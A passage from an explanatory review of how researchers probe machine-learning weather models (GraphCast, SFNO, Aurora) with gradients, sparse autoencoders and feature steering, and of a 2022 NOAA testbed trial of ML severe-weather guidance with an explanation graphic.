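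The two sets of maps looked similar. Both showed the strongest moisture sensitivity along a narrow filament inside an atmospheric river west of Portugal, with negative values on either side. A sharper contrast between moist and dry air would therefore have strengthened the winds. For the north–south wind, both showed the same S-shaped pattern off the Portuguese coast. When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas moved west, as expected if the weather that affects the forecast travels east.

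SFNO's sensitivity maps were coarser than the physical model's, and their peaks were generally lower. They also showed sensitivity high in the atmosphere that Baño-Medina and colleagues couldn't explain physically and suspect is spurious. The largest difference was SFNO's heavy dependence on geopotential, which is roughly the height of a pressure surface. In the physical model, geopotential follows from the other variables, but SFNO takes it in as a separate input. SFNO's sensitivity may therefore be split somewhat arbitrarily between geopotential and temperature, as can happen with correlated predictors. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same dependence for two Pacific typhoons.

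They also changed the starting conditions and reran the forecast. They scaled the gradient so that the largest changes were about 1 m/s in wind and 1 K in temperature, which are realistic errors for an estimate of the current weather. Adding the changes raised the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting them lowered it by about as much. When they moved the same changes 20 degrees west, the forecast hardly responded, which shows that the effect depended on the location of the changes and not just their size.

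The rerun shows that the gradients describe SFNO well for changes of realistic size. The evidence that SFNO has learned the right physics is weaker, because it comes from the comparison with the adjoint. Baño-Medina and colleagues call this comparison purely qualitative because the two models have different initial data, variables and grids. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although they argue that a storm present in 0.01 per cent of the samples could hardly have influenced the model. Still, a physical model's gradients are a more demanding reference than a meteorologist's expectations, because they specify the pattern across the whole map before anyone sees the learned model's gradients.

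Xynthia's central pressure responded less to changes in the starting conditions in SFNO than in the physical model. This disagreement is harder to dismiss because a storm's central pressure should fall as its winds strengthen. SFNO may not link its variables as tightly as the atmosphere does.

### The Pacific Northwest heatwave

Any single gradient of a learned model describes only very small changes, so Baño-Medina and colleagues are only partly right that these gradients are free of the linear assumption that limits adjoints. The advantage of a learned model's gradients is that they take little enough computation to recalculate after every change.

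Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, used this to look for starting conditions that would have produced a better forecast of the June 2021 heatwave. They ran GraphCast, measured its error against what happened, and calculated the gradient of that error with respect to the starting conditions. They then moved the starting conditions a little in the direction that reduced the error:

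xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η × ∂L/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the starting state after i adjustments, L is the forecast error and η sets the size of each adjustment. Repeating the adjustment many times cut the ten-day error over the Pacific Northwest by more than 90 per cent. The new starting conditions reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design, by a similar amount. This suggests that the procedure mostly corrected errors in the estimate of the initial weather rather than errors peculiar to GraphCast.

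A larger sample made that less likely. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025, revised June 2026) repeated the procedure for 732 forecasts, two a day throughout 2020. It compared GraphCast's forecasts with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, on which GraphCast was trained. GraphCast's average ten-day error fell by 86 per cent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 per cent. Pangu-Weather gained far less this time. Its four-day error fell by 21 per cent on average, against 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse.

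Vonich and Hakim conclude that the new starting conditions mix real corrections with adjustments that suit only GraphCast. The 21 per cent may understate the real corrections, because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of GraphCast's two starting times and has no input for vertical motion.

The evidence is mixed on whether the corrections are physically realistic. Averaged over the year, they strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Independent balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so the average correction is physically reasonable. But adding only the average correction to the starting conditions reduced the error by 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to each day. A map of how much the corrections varied also shows a faint outline of GraphCast's internal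 mesh, which is a feature of the model rather than the atmosphere.

Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, tested the heatwave result more directly. They ran eight learned models from two published sets of improved starting conditions, including Vonich and Hakim's, and found a large spread in accuracy. They also ran 1,000-member ensembles with another model, NeuralGCM, and found that many different starting conditions led to an accurate forecast. They suggest that the forecasts improve because errors cancel. For example, if a model loses 2 °C too much heat over ten days, starting it 2 °C too warm gives the correct temperature on day ten.

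Vonich and Hakim also considered whether their procedure finds adversarial examples like the ones that drove up GREMLIN's radar estimates. They reply that their corrections lower the error instead of raising it, and that a single starting state has to keep the forecast close to 56 consecutive observed states over 14 days. The corrections are therefore unlikely to be meaningless noise, but they could still be offsetting the model's own errors, such as a bias that grows steadily over the 14 days.

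In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow quickly at small scales and spread to larger ones. This butterfly effect is the usual explanation for why detailed forecasts fail after about two weeks. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models*, found that none of the learned models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. If GraphCast's atmosphere is easier to predict than the real one, its gradients over 20 or 30 days describe that easier atmosphere rather than the real one. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists have assumed. Their experiments can't settle this, because they used a version of GraphCast with a grid too coarse to represent the small scales.

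A forecaster couldn't use the improved starting conditions, because finding them requires knowing what the weather did. The Xynthia method avoids this limitation, since anyone can choose a region and a quantity and calculate the gradient before a storm arrives. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a summary from the study's home institute, CW3E, proposes using maps of these gradients to plan the flights that drop instruments into atmospheric rivers. Doyle's slides on ECMWF's events site, also prepared with observing campaigns in mind, describe five-day GraphCast sensitivities for Storm Pedro, which caused flooding in France in February 2026. That work measured the forecast's error against the reanalysis, so it was also done in hindsight.

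### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gradients measure how sensitive the forecast is to the starting conditions but reveal little about the computation in between. GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, and each of its 16 layers updates 512 numbers at every point using information from connected points. These numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret individually because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

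A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call the patterns features. The autoencoder calculates an activation for every feature and keeps only the k largest, setting the others to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those k features:

α = TopK(W_enc (v − b))

v̂ = W_dec α + b

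Here v is the list of 512 numbers at one point, α is the list of activations, v̂ is the reconstruction and b is a constant offset. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and each column of W_dec is one feature. Training adjusts the weights to make v̂ as close to v as possible over a very large number of examples, and it uses no labels such as "hurricane".

In a small example, a point has two neurons with values (5, 4), and the dictionary contains three features: A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). The autoencoder can represent (5, 4) as 5 of A plus 2 of B, leaving C at zero. If A corresponds to moist air and B to daytime, the activations separate these two signals, which the first neuron mixes.

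MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast's internal activations. They collected the activations by running the model for one step from each six-hourly map in 40 years of ERA5, which gave 2.39 billion examples per layer. Their main autoencoder covers the eighth layer and has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any point.

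Many of the features varied in a daily or yearly cycle. Some were active in deserts in the early morning, some in rainforests by day, and some along the tropical rain belt. Two followed the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic. GraphCast neither takes in nor forecasts sea ice, so it may have inferred the ice from other variables. MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation. Polar air temperature also follows the ice through the year, so the features could be tracking temperature.

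Autoencoders trained on GraphCast and on a copy with random weights both produced features with daily and yearly cycles. These cycles can therefore come from the weather data alone, and aren't evidence that GraphCast has learned anything. Judged by eye, the trained model's features looked much more like weather patterns, while the random model's mostly marked particular regions of the globe.

### Matching a feature to hurricanes

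MacMillan and Ouellette looked for a tropical cyclone feature using a dataset in which people had marked cyclones on weather maps. For each feature, they fitted a simple model, called a probe, that estimates from the feature's activation whether a mesh point lies inside a cyclone. Researchers have used similar probes on networks that forecast rain.

Feature 3243 had the highest F1 score, 0.48. F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), so this corresponds to a critical success index of about 0.32. The score is modest, but the test is hard because it counts every mesh point, and about 10,000 points lie outside a cyclone for each one inside. The best single neuron scored 0.01. On maps, the feature tracked Hurricane Ida to landfall in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis across the Pacific in 2019.

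The autoencoders did less well on other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron scored 0.30, better than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. For blocking, where a stationary high-pressure system holds the weather in place for days, no feature in any autoencoder scored above 0.1. Blocking matters to forecasters because it can prolong heatwaves and cold spells. GraphCast may represent it in a way that a single feature can't capture, or over an area too large for a method that analyses one mesh point at a time.

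### Changing the feature and watching the storm

A feature can match hurricanes on a map without affecting the forecast, because the model's activations carry a great deal of information about the input and later layers may ignore some of it. To test whether a feature has an effect, researchers have to change it and see whether the forecast changes.

MacMillan and Ouellette varied the strength of one GraphCast feature in forecasts of Hurricane Ida. They ran the model for ten days from midday on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to strengthen rapidly. At the eighth layer of every six-hour step, they multiplied the activation of feature 3243 by 1 + γ, with values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5, and left all other features unchanged. They also kept the part of the 512 numbers that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that its errors wouldn't affect the result.

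Ida's strongest winds rose steadily with γ, and its central pressure fell. At γ = 0.5, the storm grew without limit and became unphysical. At the other values, it kept roughly the same path and died out over land as usual. MacMillan and Ouellette report that every tropical cyclone they tried responded similarly.

They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. In a mature hurricane, the pressure gradient that pulls air inwards roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling wind:

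g × ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f × v

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed and f depends on latitude. At 50 km from the eye at Ida's latitude, the pressure gradient must steepen by about 40 per cent for the wind to rise from 50 to 60 m/s. An intervention that sped up the wind without steepening the gradient would break this balance. For moderate values of γ, the wind and the pressure changed together as the equation requires. Conservation of mass and the vertical balance between pressure and weight also largely held.

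This is much better evidence than the match on the map, because it shows that GraphCast's later layers respond to the feature in the direction its name implies. Weakening the feature also weakened the storm, which suggests that GraphCast uses the feature in ordinary forecasts, not only when it is artificially strengthened.

The physical checks are less conclusive about what the feature means. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the later layers may correct the altered state, in which case the balance reflects GraphCast's general tendency to produce realistic weather. Researchers at Rice University found that learned models can break this balance near a storm's centre in wind fields that look convincing (*AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*).

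MacMillan and Ouellette don't report changing an unrelated feature by the same amount, a control equivalent to moving the Xynthia changes 20 degrees west. Without that control, it's unclear how specific the effect is, because other features active near the eye might strengthen Ida just as much. The method also multiplies an existing activation, so it can strengthen or weaken a storm that GraphCast has recognised but can't show why GraphCast recognised it.

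### Five autoencoders for the same model

If feature 3243 were a fixed part of GraphCast, another autoencoder trained on the same layer should find it too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders for each of GraphCast's 16 layers, varying only the random starting point within each set of five. They compared the features with 205 tropical cyclones from 2018 and 2019, using each storm's position, intensity and surrounding pattern of low pressure.

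All five autoencoders for the eighth layer learned features that follow cyclones, but the features differed between autoencoders. The best feature's typical F1 score for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. It was much higher than the second-best feature's score in one autoencoder and almost the same in another. In one autoencoder, the feature that best matched position was different from the one that best matched the pressure pattern.

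In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder that learned B and C but not A would write (5, 4) as 5 of B plus 4 of C, which is just as sparse and accurate as 5 of A plus 2 of B. The model's internal numbers are the same in both cases, but only one autoencoder has a "moist air" feature.

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for something that stays the same between autoencoders. They calculated how many features effectively share the match with each attribute:

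N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total match. Four features with equal shares give N = 4, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9. In the main autoencoder, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. A much smaller group of features, with an effective size of about four, matched both position and pressure pattern. The other autoencoders and layers also spread each attribute over several features, with some overlap, but the numbers varied.

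The figure for intensity probably overstates how widely GraphCast spreads that information. Liu and colleagues' measure gives a high score to a feature whose activation is typically close to the storm's intensity on a common scale, even if the two don't rise and fall together. Many features could score well by being moderately active most of the time.

The best feature in their main autoencoder also tracked some stages of a storm better than others. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy as the storm formed, reached an F1 score of 0.85 at the storm's peak, and faded before the cyclone dissipated. This makes it of little use to forecasters, because the signal is clearest when the hurricane is already obvious on satellite images.

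Liu and colleagues also compared the features with the weather six hours later, which GraphCast forecasts. In the early layers, the best feature matched the cyclone's current position more closely. From the eighth layer onwards, it matched the later position better. This suggests that GraphCast moves the storm forward partway through its calculation. They describe their evidence as showing "correspondence rather than use". They altered nothing inside the model, so MacMillan and Ouellette's experiment on a single autoencoder remains the main evidence that GraphCast uses a cyclone feature.

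### Aurora and a tool for exploring GraphCast

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) studies a small version of Aurora, a global transformer model. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to Aurora's internal values over the United States in 2005. The strongest direction accounted for 24 per cent of the variation and separated winter from summer. Seventeen stormy days from that year's hurricane season did not form a group distinct from 30 calm days.

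Neither result is surprising. Seasons dominate the input, and even a copy of GraphCast with random weights had features with a yearly cycle. The storm test summarised the whole country in a few averages, so a hurricane over Florida would have barely changed them. Kasteleyn and Lucic defined storms by wind speed alone and note that their sample was small. The storm result doesn't show that Aurora lacks an internal representation of storms.

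They also applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the Great Storm of 1987, which hit north-western Europe. The maps highlighted the cyclone's head and its fronts. To test the maps, they masked the 1 per cent of input pixels with the highest relevance in the North Atlantic area, and the forecast of surface pressure changed 3.31 times as much as when they masked random pixels. The maps passed this faithfulness test, but random pixels are a weak baseline because most of them lie over quiet weather. A better comparison would mask the 1 per cent of pixels with the strongest winds, and if that changed the forecast as much, the relevance map would add nothing to a weather chart.

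Kasteleyn and Lucic also found that surface wind contributed to internal features associated with the upper troposphere, at about 150 hPa, and took this as a sign that Aurora had learned the storm's vertical structure. Baño-Medina and colleagues found a link between the upper atmosphere and surface winds in SFNO and suspected it was spurious. The two links run in opposite directions and come from different storms, so both interpretations may be right. But neither team was testing a prediction, so the confirmation bias that affects the hazard case studies could have influenced these interpretations too.

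*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents a visual tool for exploring GraphCast's internal values. Even the small version of GraphCast has about 84 million of these for a single six-hour step. The user circles a feature on a weather map, and the tool shows the neurons most active there, the main directions of variation, and other parts of the globe where the internal values are similar.

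In one example, Tempest and colleagues circled a low-pressure trough over North America in March 2016. The main direction of variation had a pair of positive and negative areas at each trough around the northern mid-latitudes. These pairs moved east with the troughs over the next day and were fainter in a June example. In another example, they circled the southern edge of the Sahara, and the main direction closely followed humidity across the tropics.

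The tool also produced results that nobody could explain. One of the neurons that marked the troughs was strongly active over most of Africa and contributed to the humidity pattern. The overlap with humidity could reflect a physical link, or the neuron may serve several functions. The similarity maps showed a clear wave pattern for one region that Tempest and colleagues chose but no obvious pattern for another. They fairly describe the tool as a way to generate hypotheses for more careful work.

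### How much of a forecast a feature explains

Researchers name only the features they can interpret, so the named features may not be representative. MacMillan and Ouellette discuss about a dozen of their 4,096 features individually and describe the strongest daily ones as a mix of interpretable and less interpretable. They chose the cyclone feature because it matched cyclones better than the other 4,095, so a reasonable match was likely. Its effect on Ida is stronger evidence because the selection did not guarantee it. Nobody has reported what share of a random sample of features meteorologists could clearly name. Ideally, the sample would be mixed with features from a model with random weights, and the meteorologists would not know which were which.

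MacMillan and Ouellette found several autoencoder features in GraphCast that activate at the points of the model's mesh whatever the weather, probably because some mesh points have more long-range connections than others. They don't know whether these features make forecasts worse. A developer could find out by suppressing them and measuring the forecast error, and such tests may be a more practical use of autoencoders than explaining individual storms.

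Even a well-named feature accounts for little of a forecast. One layer has 32 active features at each of 40,962 points, or about 1.3 million activations per step, and a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps through 16 layers. GraphCast also passes information along more than 300,000 connections between points, which neither group's autoencoders covered. The Ida experiment shows that one feature affects the storm's strength, but it doesn't explain why GraphCast forecast that strength, because nobody has traced which inputs activate the feature or how later layers convert it into a wind forecast.

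None of these studies tested its method with forecasters, and no published experiment appears to have given them gradient maps or autoencoder features from a global model. Tempest and colleagues designed their tool for meteorologists as well as computer scientists but report no trial with either. Gradient maps are probably closer to being useful to working forecasters. They take seconds or minutes to compute, and they can show a hurricane specialist a patch of ocean where a new aircraft measurement would be worth comparing with the model's starting conditions. A mismatch would give her a specific reason to doubt the forecast. A cyclone feature would currently show her that GraphCast has detected a hurricane, which she can already see in its forecast.

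## The 2022 Hazardous Weather Testbed experiment

Forecasters have used an explanation tool in at least one experiment that scored their forecasts, at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where NOAA brings forecasters and researchers together every spring to try out experimental tools. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasters drew better outlooks when they had machine-learning guidance and a graphic meant to explain it. But nobody had the guidance without the graphic, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the explanation helped.

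### Two groups and six outlooks a day

The experiment ran online because of the pandemic, on weekdays from 2 May to 3 June 2022. Participants used the Warn-on-Forecast System, an ensemble of storm simulations. Flora and colleagues had built the tornado, hail and wind models they compared in 2022 from these simulations. Each day the organisers moved the system's 900 km-wide area to wherever they expected severe storms. The system produced a new set of 18 forecasts every half-hour.

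The control group had the ensemble's usual products, such as maps of storm rotation and wind speed. The other group also had the machine-learning guidance and the graphic. The guidance outlines the area where the ensemble forecasts each storm to travel over 30 minutes and gives the probability that the storm will produce a tornado, hail at least 1 inch (2.5 cm) across, or gusts of at least 50 knots (93 km/h).

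Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, many of them researchers or model developers. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, and participants spent part of the week in each. The two groups met in separate video calls, and the group with the guidance started each session with a short introduction to the guidance.

*Spring Forecasting Experiment 2022*, the organisers' report by Clark, Jirak and colleagues, gives the timetable. From 2:15 pm Central time, each participant drew tornado, hail and wind outlooks for 4 to 5 pm and for 5 to 6 pm. Each outlook was a map with contours showing the probability of the hazard within 25 miles of each point. At 3:15 pm they began revising their outlooks with newer ensemble output, then filled in a survey before they knew how the forecasts had turned out. The organisers averaged the outlooks of participants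 from outside the Weather Service into one consensus outlook per group.

### Better outlooks

Flora and colleagues compared the outlooks with storm reports. Over the five weeks there were 815 reports of severe wind in the forecast hours but only 70 of tornadoes.

One of their main scores was the area under the performance curve. They drew the curve by turning each probability outlook into a yes-or-no forecast at a series of thresholds and calculating the probability of detection and the success ratio at each one. Suppose 100 grid cells were near a severe wind report. If the 15 per cent contour encloses 120 cells, including 60 of those 100, the probability of detection is 0.6 and the success ratio is 0.5. If the 30 per cent contour encloses 40 cells, including 30 of the 100, the probability of detection is 0.3 and the success ratio is 0.75. A larger area under the curve means more events caught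 for the same proportion of false alarms. Like the critical success index, the score does not include correct forecasts of no severe weather.

For hail and wind, the area was 20 to 25 per cent larger for the Weather Service forecasters with the guidance than for those without it. For tornadoes it was more than 50 per cent larger, though Flora and colleagues warn that this figure is based on few events. These gains are relative, so a 22 per cent gain would raise an area of 0.40 to about 0.49.

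The forecasters with the guidance also had the most reliable outlooks and the highest Brier skill scores for all three hazards. Their wind probabilities were still too low, especially above 40 per cent. Flora and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen place near a report had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen place with no report nearby. It was 0.91 for hail, 0.90 for wind and 0.83 for tornadoes, where guessing would give 0.5. These scores somewhat overstate the forecasters' skill, because they include credit for every quiet area forecast correctly.

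The consensus outlook that researchers and developers made with the guidance scored about as well as Weather Service forecasters did without it, or better. Most of the researchers and developers had used the guidance for no more than two or three days. Averaging several people's outlooks tends to cancel individual errors, which may explain some of their success, so the result doesn't show that the guidance can replace experience.

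Forecasters with the guidance did not always draw larger areas than the control forecasters. On 3 May, the Weather Service forecasters with the guidance drew a severe wind area nearly ten times as large as that of the control forecasters, who badly underestimated the event. The guidance had highlighted north-western Ohio, where the raw ensemble gave only a weak signal and severe wind was later reported. On 26 May, the control forecasters drew an area six times as large as the forecasters with the guidance did, and one forecaster with the guidance drew a small area that matched the reports well. When the forecasters with the guidance did poorly, so did the control forecasters.

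The wind result needs some caution because people's reports were both the training data for the guidance and the evidence for scoring the outlooks. Wind below the severe threshold can bring down trees and lead to a report. Flora and colleagues suggest the models may be good at identifying these near-severe winds, which would make the outlooks match the reports better without improving predictions of truly severe wind. The Colorado State forests may have a similar problem in the Mid-Atlantic.

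### Ratings, confidence and workload

The next day, participants rated each outlook from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) against the storm reports, radar estimates of hail size and official warnings. They had 72 outlooks to rate each day, since each hazard and hour had an initial and a revised version from six sources. Outlooks from the Weather Service forecasters with the guidance received higher ratings than outlooks from those without it for all three hazards, most clearly for wind, and the differences were statistically significant. The consensus outlooks with the guidance also received higher ratings on average, but the differences were not significant.

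The ratings are weaker evidence than the scores. Some participants rated their own outlooks, although most ratings came from other people. The organisers describe several of that spring's model comparisons as blinded, but not this one, so the raters may have known which outlooks came from the group with the guidance. The significance test also treats every rating as independent, although many people rated the same outlook.

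Participants with the guidance were not significantly more confident in their forecasts than the control group, and both groups typically described themselves as moderately confident. Most of those with the guidance nevertheless wrote that it had helped their confidence. They most commonly said they had used it to adjust the position of contours and the size of the probabilities in their outlooks. Many also felt able to issue higher probabilities when the guidance agreed with what they expected, but became less confident when it disagreed. This is sensible if the guidance is good, but the survey can't show whether they doubted the guidance on the right occasions.

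Participants who had the guidance reported viewing more ensemble products than the control group. Flora and colleagues had expected them to view fewer, because the guidance combines many of those products into one probability. The control group most often reported viewing 6 to 10 products, while the group with the guidance more often reported 11 to 15, or 16 or more. Clark and colleagues suggest that participants may have just added the guidance to their usual products. Flora and colleagues think people may also have looked for other evidence when the guidance highlighted an unexpected area.

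Flora and colleagues say the extra products could explain part of the improvement in the scores, but note that earlier research found no reliable link between viewing more products and forecasting better. They relied on participants' own estimates instead of recording which products each person opened, so this experiment can't settle the question.

### What the graphic showed

Participants could click on a storm's track to open the graphic, which showed five predictors for the chosen hazard. For each predictor, it marked where the storm's value fell among the values for past storms that had produced a report of that hazard. For hail, it might show that the storm's updraft was stronger than in 80 per cent of past storms with hail reports.

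The five predictors were the same for every storm and for both types of model behind the guidance, a logistic regression and a random forest. The graphic would therefore be identical even if the regression gave a storm a 20 per cent chance of hail and the forest gave it 45 per cent. Flora and colleagues chose the predictors by combining several ranking methods with their own judgement as meteorologists.

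The graphic therefore gave context for a forecast but did not show how much any predictor had raised or lowered the probability. It would look the same for the 2022 hail model that had the wrong sign for reflectivity as for a model with the right sign. It would also look the same if someone scrambled the model's weights, so it would fail the randomisation test used on heatmaps.

The comparison was also only with past severe storms, which limits how much a forecaster can infer from it. Suppose a storm has an instability value typical of past hail storms, one that half of them exceeded. If 45 per cent of storms without hail also exceeded that value, knowing that a storm lies above it would raise a 10 per cent chance of hail only to about 11 per cent. The forecaster would need to see both groups of storms to judge how much a value matters.

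The graphic could still be useful. If the guidance gives a 70 per cent chance of hail for a storm whose rotation is weaker than in nearly all past hail storms, the forecaster has a reason to look again. But the graphic's effect on forecasts, whatever it was, would be evidence about this kind of context and only weak evidence about SHAP charts or heatmaps, which are meant to show what the model did.

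### How participants received it

Most participants rated the graphic at least somewhat useful for every hazard, though slightly less useful than the guidance itself. Flora and colleagues count 104 of 122 respondents as having reported using the graphic, but in many of the written comments, participants said they had barely used it or hadn't used it at all. The reasons were unfamiliarity and not knowing how the information should change an outlook. Ratings from participants who barely used the graphic are weak evidence that it was useful.

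Some who did use it said they understood the model's inputs better and felt more confident as a result. Others said it added to an already excessive amount of information. Many comments were neutral.

Participants also saw a still image that compared the fixed set of five predictors with a set chosen separately for each storm. The storm-specific set was the most popular choice, followed by no preference. One participant wanted the fixed set where severe wind is common and the storm-specific set where it is rare. Another suggested two or three predictors from each. The participants had never forecast with the storm-specific set, and nobody tested whether it would lead to better outlooks.

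A storm-specific version would also require choosing the five predictors that mattered for each storm. Because predictors are correlated, SHAP, tree interpreter and other methods could pick different ones. The fixed set avoids this problem because it involves no attribution.

### The missing group

*Evaluation of the Warn-on-Forecast Machine Learning System*, a conference abstract by Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2023), describes the 2022 experiment as a data denial experiment. In this design, one group forecasts without a source of information, and the difference in skill between the groups measures the value of that source. The control group had neither the probabilities nor the graphic, so the difference measures their combined value.

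| Group | Ensemble products | Machine-learning probabilities | Explanation graphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | no | no |
| With guidance | yes | yes | yes |
| Missing | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the control forecasters scored 0.40 and those with the guidance and graphic scored 0.49. If forecasters with the probabilities alone would have scored 0.49, the graphic added nothing. If they would have scored 0.45, it added 0.04, nearly half of the gain. If they would have scored 0.52, it lowered the score by 0.03, perhaps by taking time or distracting forecasters. The experiment's results fit all three cases equally well.

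Indirect evidence suggests that the outlooks improved mostly because of the probabilities. Flora and colleagues credit the improvement to the explicit probabilities, many participants barely opened the graphic, and on 3 May the guidance itself highlighted an area that the raw ensemble had nearly missed. The graphic may still have slightly improved or worsened the outlooks.

The paper's significance statement goes further, crediting both the guidance and the explainability products with "great potential for improving severe weather forecasting". The scores support that claim for the guidance but provide no separate evidence for the graphic. The paper's conclusions are more careful and call for more work on when forecasters need explanations and what those explanations should show.

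According to the conference abstract, the developers added the graphic mainly to raise confidence in the guidance. The experiment didn't show that either, since the two groups were about equally confident. As with the scores, even a clear difference in confidence could have come from the probabilities rather than the graphic.

The organisers could fairly easily have added the missing group by hiding the graphic each day from a random half of the people with the guidance, so that both halves faced the same storms. Researchers outside weather forecasting have made this comparison by showing people a model's answer first and its explanation afterwards. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy. A group with the graphic but no probabilities would also have been informative, because the graphic's comparison with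 past storms doesn't depend on the model's output.

### Other limits

Both groups used the same website, and only an honour system, with frequent reminders from facilitators, kept the control group from looking at the guidance. Any cheating would probably have made the groups more alike, so it would more likely have reduced the measured benefit than created it.

The Weather Service forecasters had applied to take part. Flora and colleagues expect such volunteers to be keener on new tools than most forecasters, and suspect that some participants trusted the guidance too much. That trust would have helped over these five weeks, because the guidance performed well, but it could be harmful on a day when the guidance failed.

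The sample is also smaller than the 260 participants given in the paper. The organisers' report lists just over 165 people in the whole testbed that spring and 260 survey responses over 21 days of this activity, so the 260 appears to be a count of responses, many from the same people on different days. For the forecast scores, the number of days matters more than the number of people or responses, because all the outlooks for one afternoon depend on the same weather. Flora and colleagues report significance tests for the ratings and survey answers but not for the gains in forecast scores.

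The graphic was new to the testbed, and forecasters' short exposure to it probably counted against it. A forecaster who first saw it on Thursday had little time to learn what an unusual value meant for the guidance. Flora and colleagues cite other research in which forecasters learned over time to concentrate on a few of the ensemble's products, which reduced their workload. The same could happen with an explanation, but it would take a longer experiment to show this.

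The task also differed from forecasters' usual work. Participants had few other duties and more than an hour to draw their outlooks, whereas a forecaster deciding on a warning has a minute or two. Weather Service offices don't issue one-hour probability outlooks. Explanations that had no effect on these outlooks might still help with warnings, and some that helped here might take too long to use during a storm.

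The experiment also could not measure selective reliance. Participants had the guidance for both the initial and the revised outlooks, so we don't know what they would have forecast without it. Flora and colleagues also did not score the guidance on its own, which would take some work because the guidance gives a probability for each storm and the outlooks give one for each place. Without that score, we can't tell whether the forecasters improved on the guidance or mostly copied it into their outlooks.

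### Later weather experiments

The guidance has since reached more forecasters through testbeds, online tutorials and workshops. NOAA's *Predicting thunderstorm hazards with WoFS and machine learning* reports that it was popular in a 2024 survey of long-time users of the ensemble. This suggests that forecasters value the probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish their value from that of the graphic.

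No published weather experiment up to October 2026 appears to have varied the explanation alone and scored the resulting forecasts. Clark, Jirak and colleagues describe the goals of two later experiments. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2023* includes comparing several kinds of machine-learning guidance and using the ensemble to update outlooks, but no test of explanations. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024* lists new one-hour outlooks and ratings of the ensemble's machine-learning probabilities against those of another learned model, but no comparison of forecasts with and without an explanation. A small test could be part of one of these activities under another name, or in a little-noticed study.

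Forecasters already see similar information in ProbSevere, a tool that gives the probability of severe weather for individual storms in the next hour. According to CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025), hovering over a storm displays its probabilities and the values of its predictors. The guide includes testbed feedback on whether ProbSevere gave forecasters more lead time or more confidence in their warnings. This feedback is forecasters' own answers about the tool as a whole, so it can't show whether the predictor values improved their warnings.

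## What forecasters say about explanations

The effect of the explanation graphic can't be separated from the effect of the guidance in the 2022 testbed scores. Other researchers have asked forecasters what they want to know about a learned model, or had them rate explanations. The responses are good evidence of which explanations forecasters would open during a shift, but weak evidence of whether those explanations would improve a warning.

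### Building explanations with the Korean weather service

*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, designed with the country's weather service. Between April 2022 and April 2023, they held 16 online meetings with the service's research institute and three consultations with outside experts. Forecasters wanted to know whether the model makes consistent errors in particular kinds of rain, where new storms are starting to form so that they know which places to watch, and how reliable the forecast is at a particular place.

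The model is an image network that forecasts rain one to six hours ahead. Its inputs are seven radar images taken ten minutes apart, the location and the date. It classifies each grid cell as no rain, light rain (1 to 10 mm an hour) or heavy rain (above 10 mm an hour). Its critical success index for heavy rain falls from 0.43 at one hour ahead to 0.07 at six hours, so forecasters have good reason to ask when they can rely on it.

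To answer the question about consistent errors, Kim and colleagues trained a second network to recognise five types of rain system, such as monsoon fronts and isolated thunderstorms. The display then shows how well the rainfall model has scored on the current type. The second network was 93 per cent accurate, but some types have few examples. The rainfall model did best on inland cyclones, which had only 24 labelled cases, so its score on them could easily mislead a forecaster.

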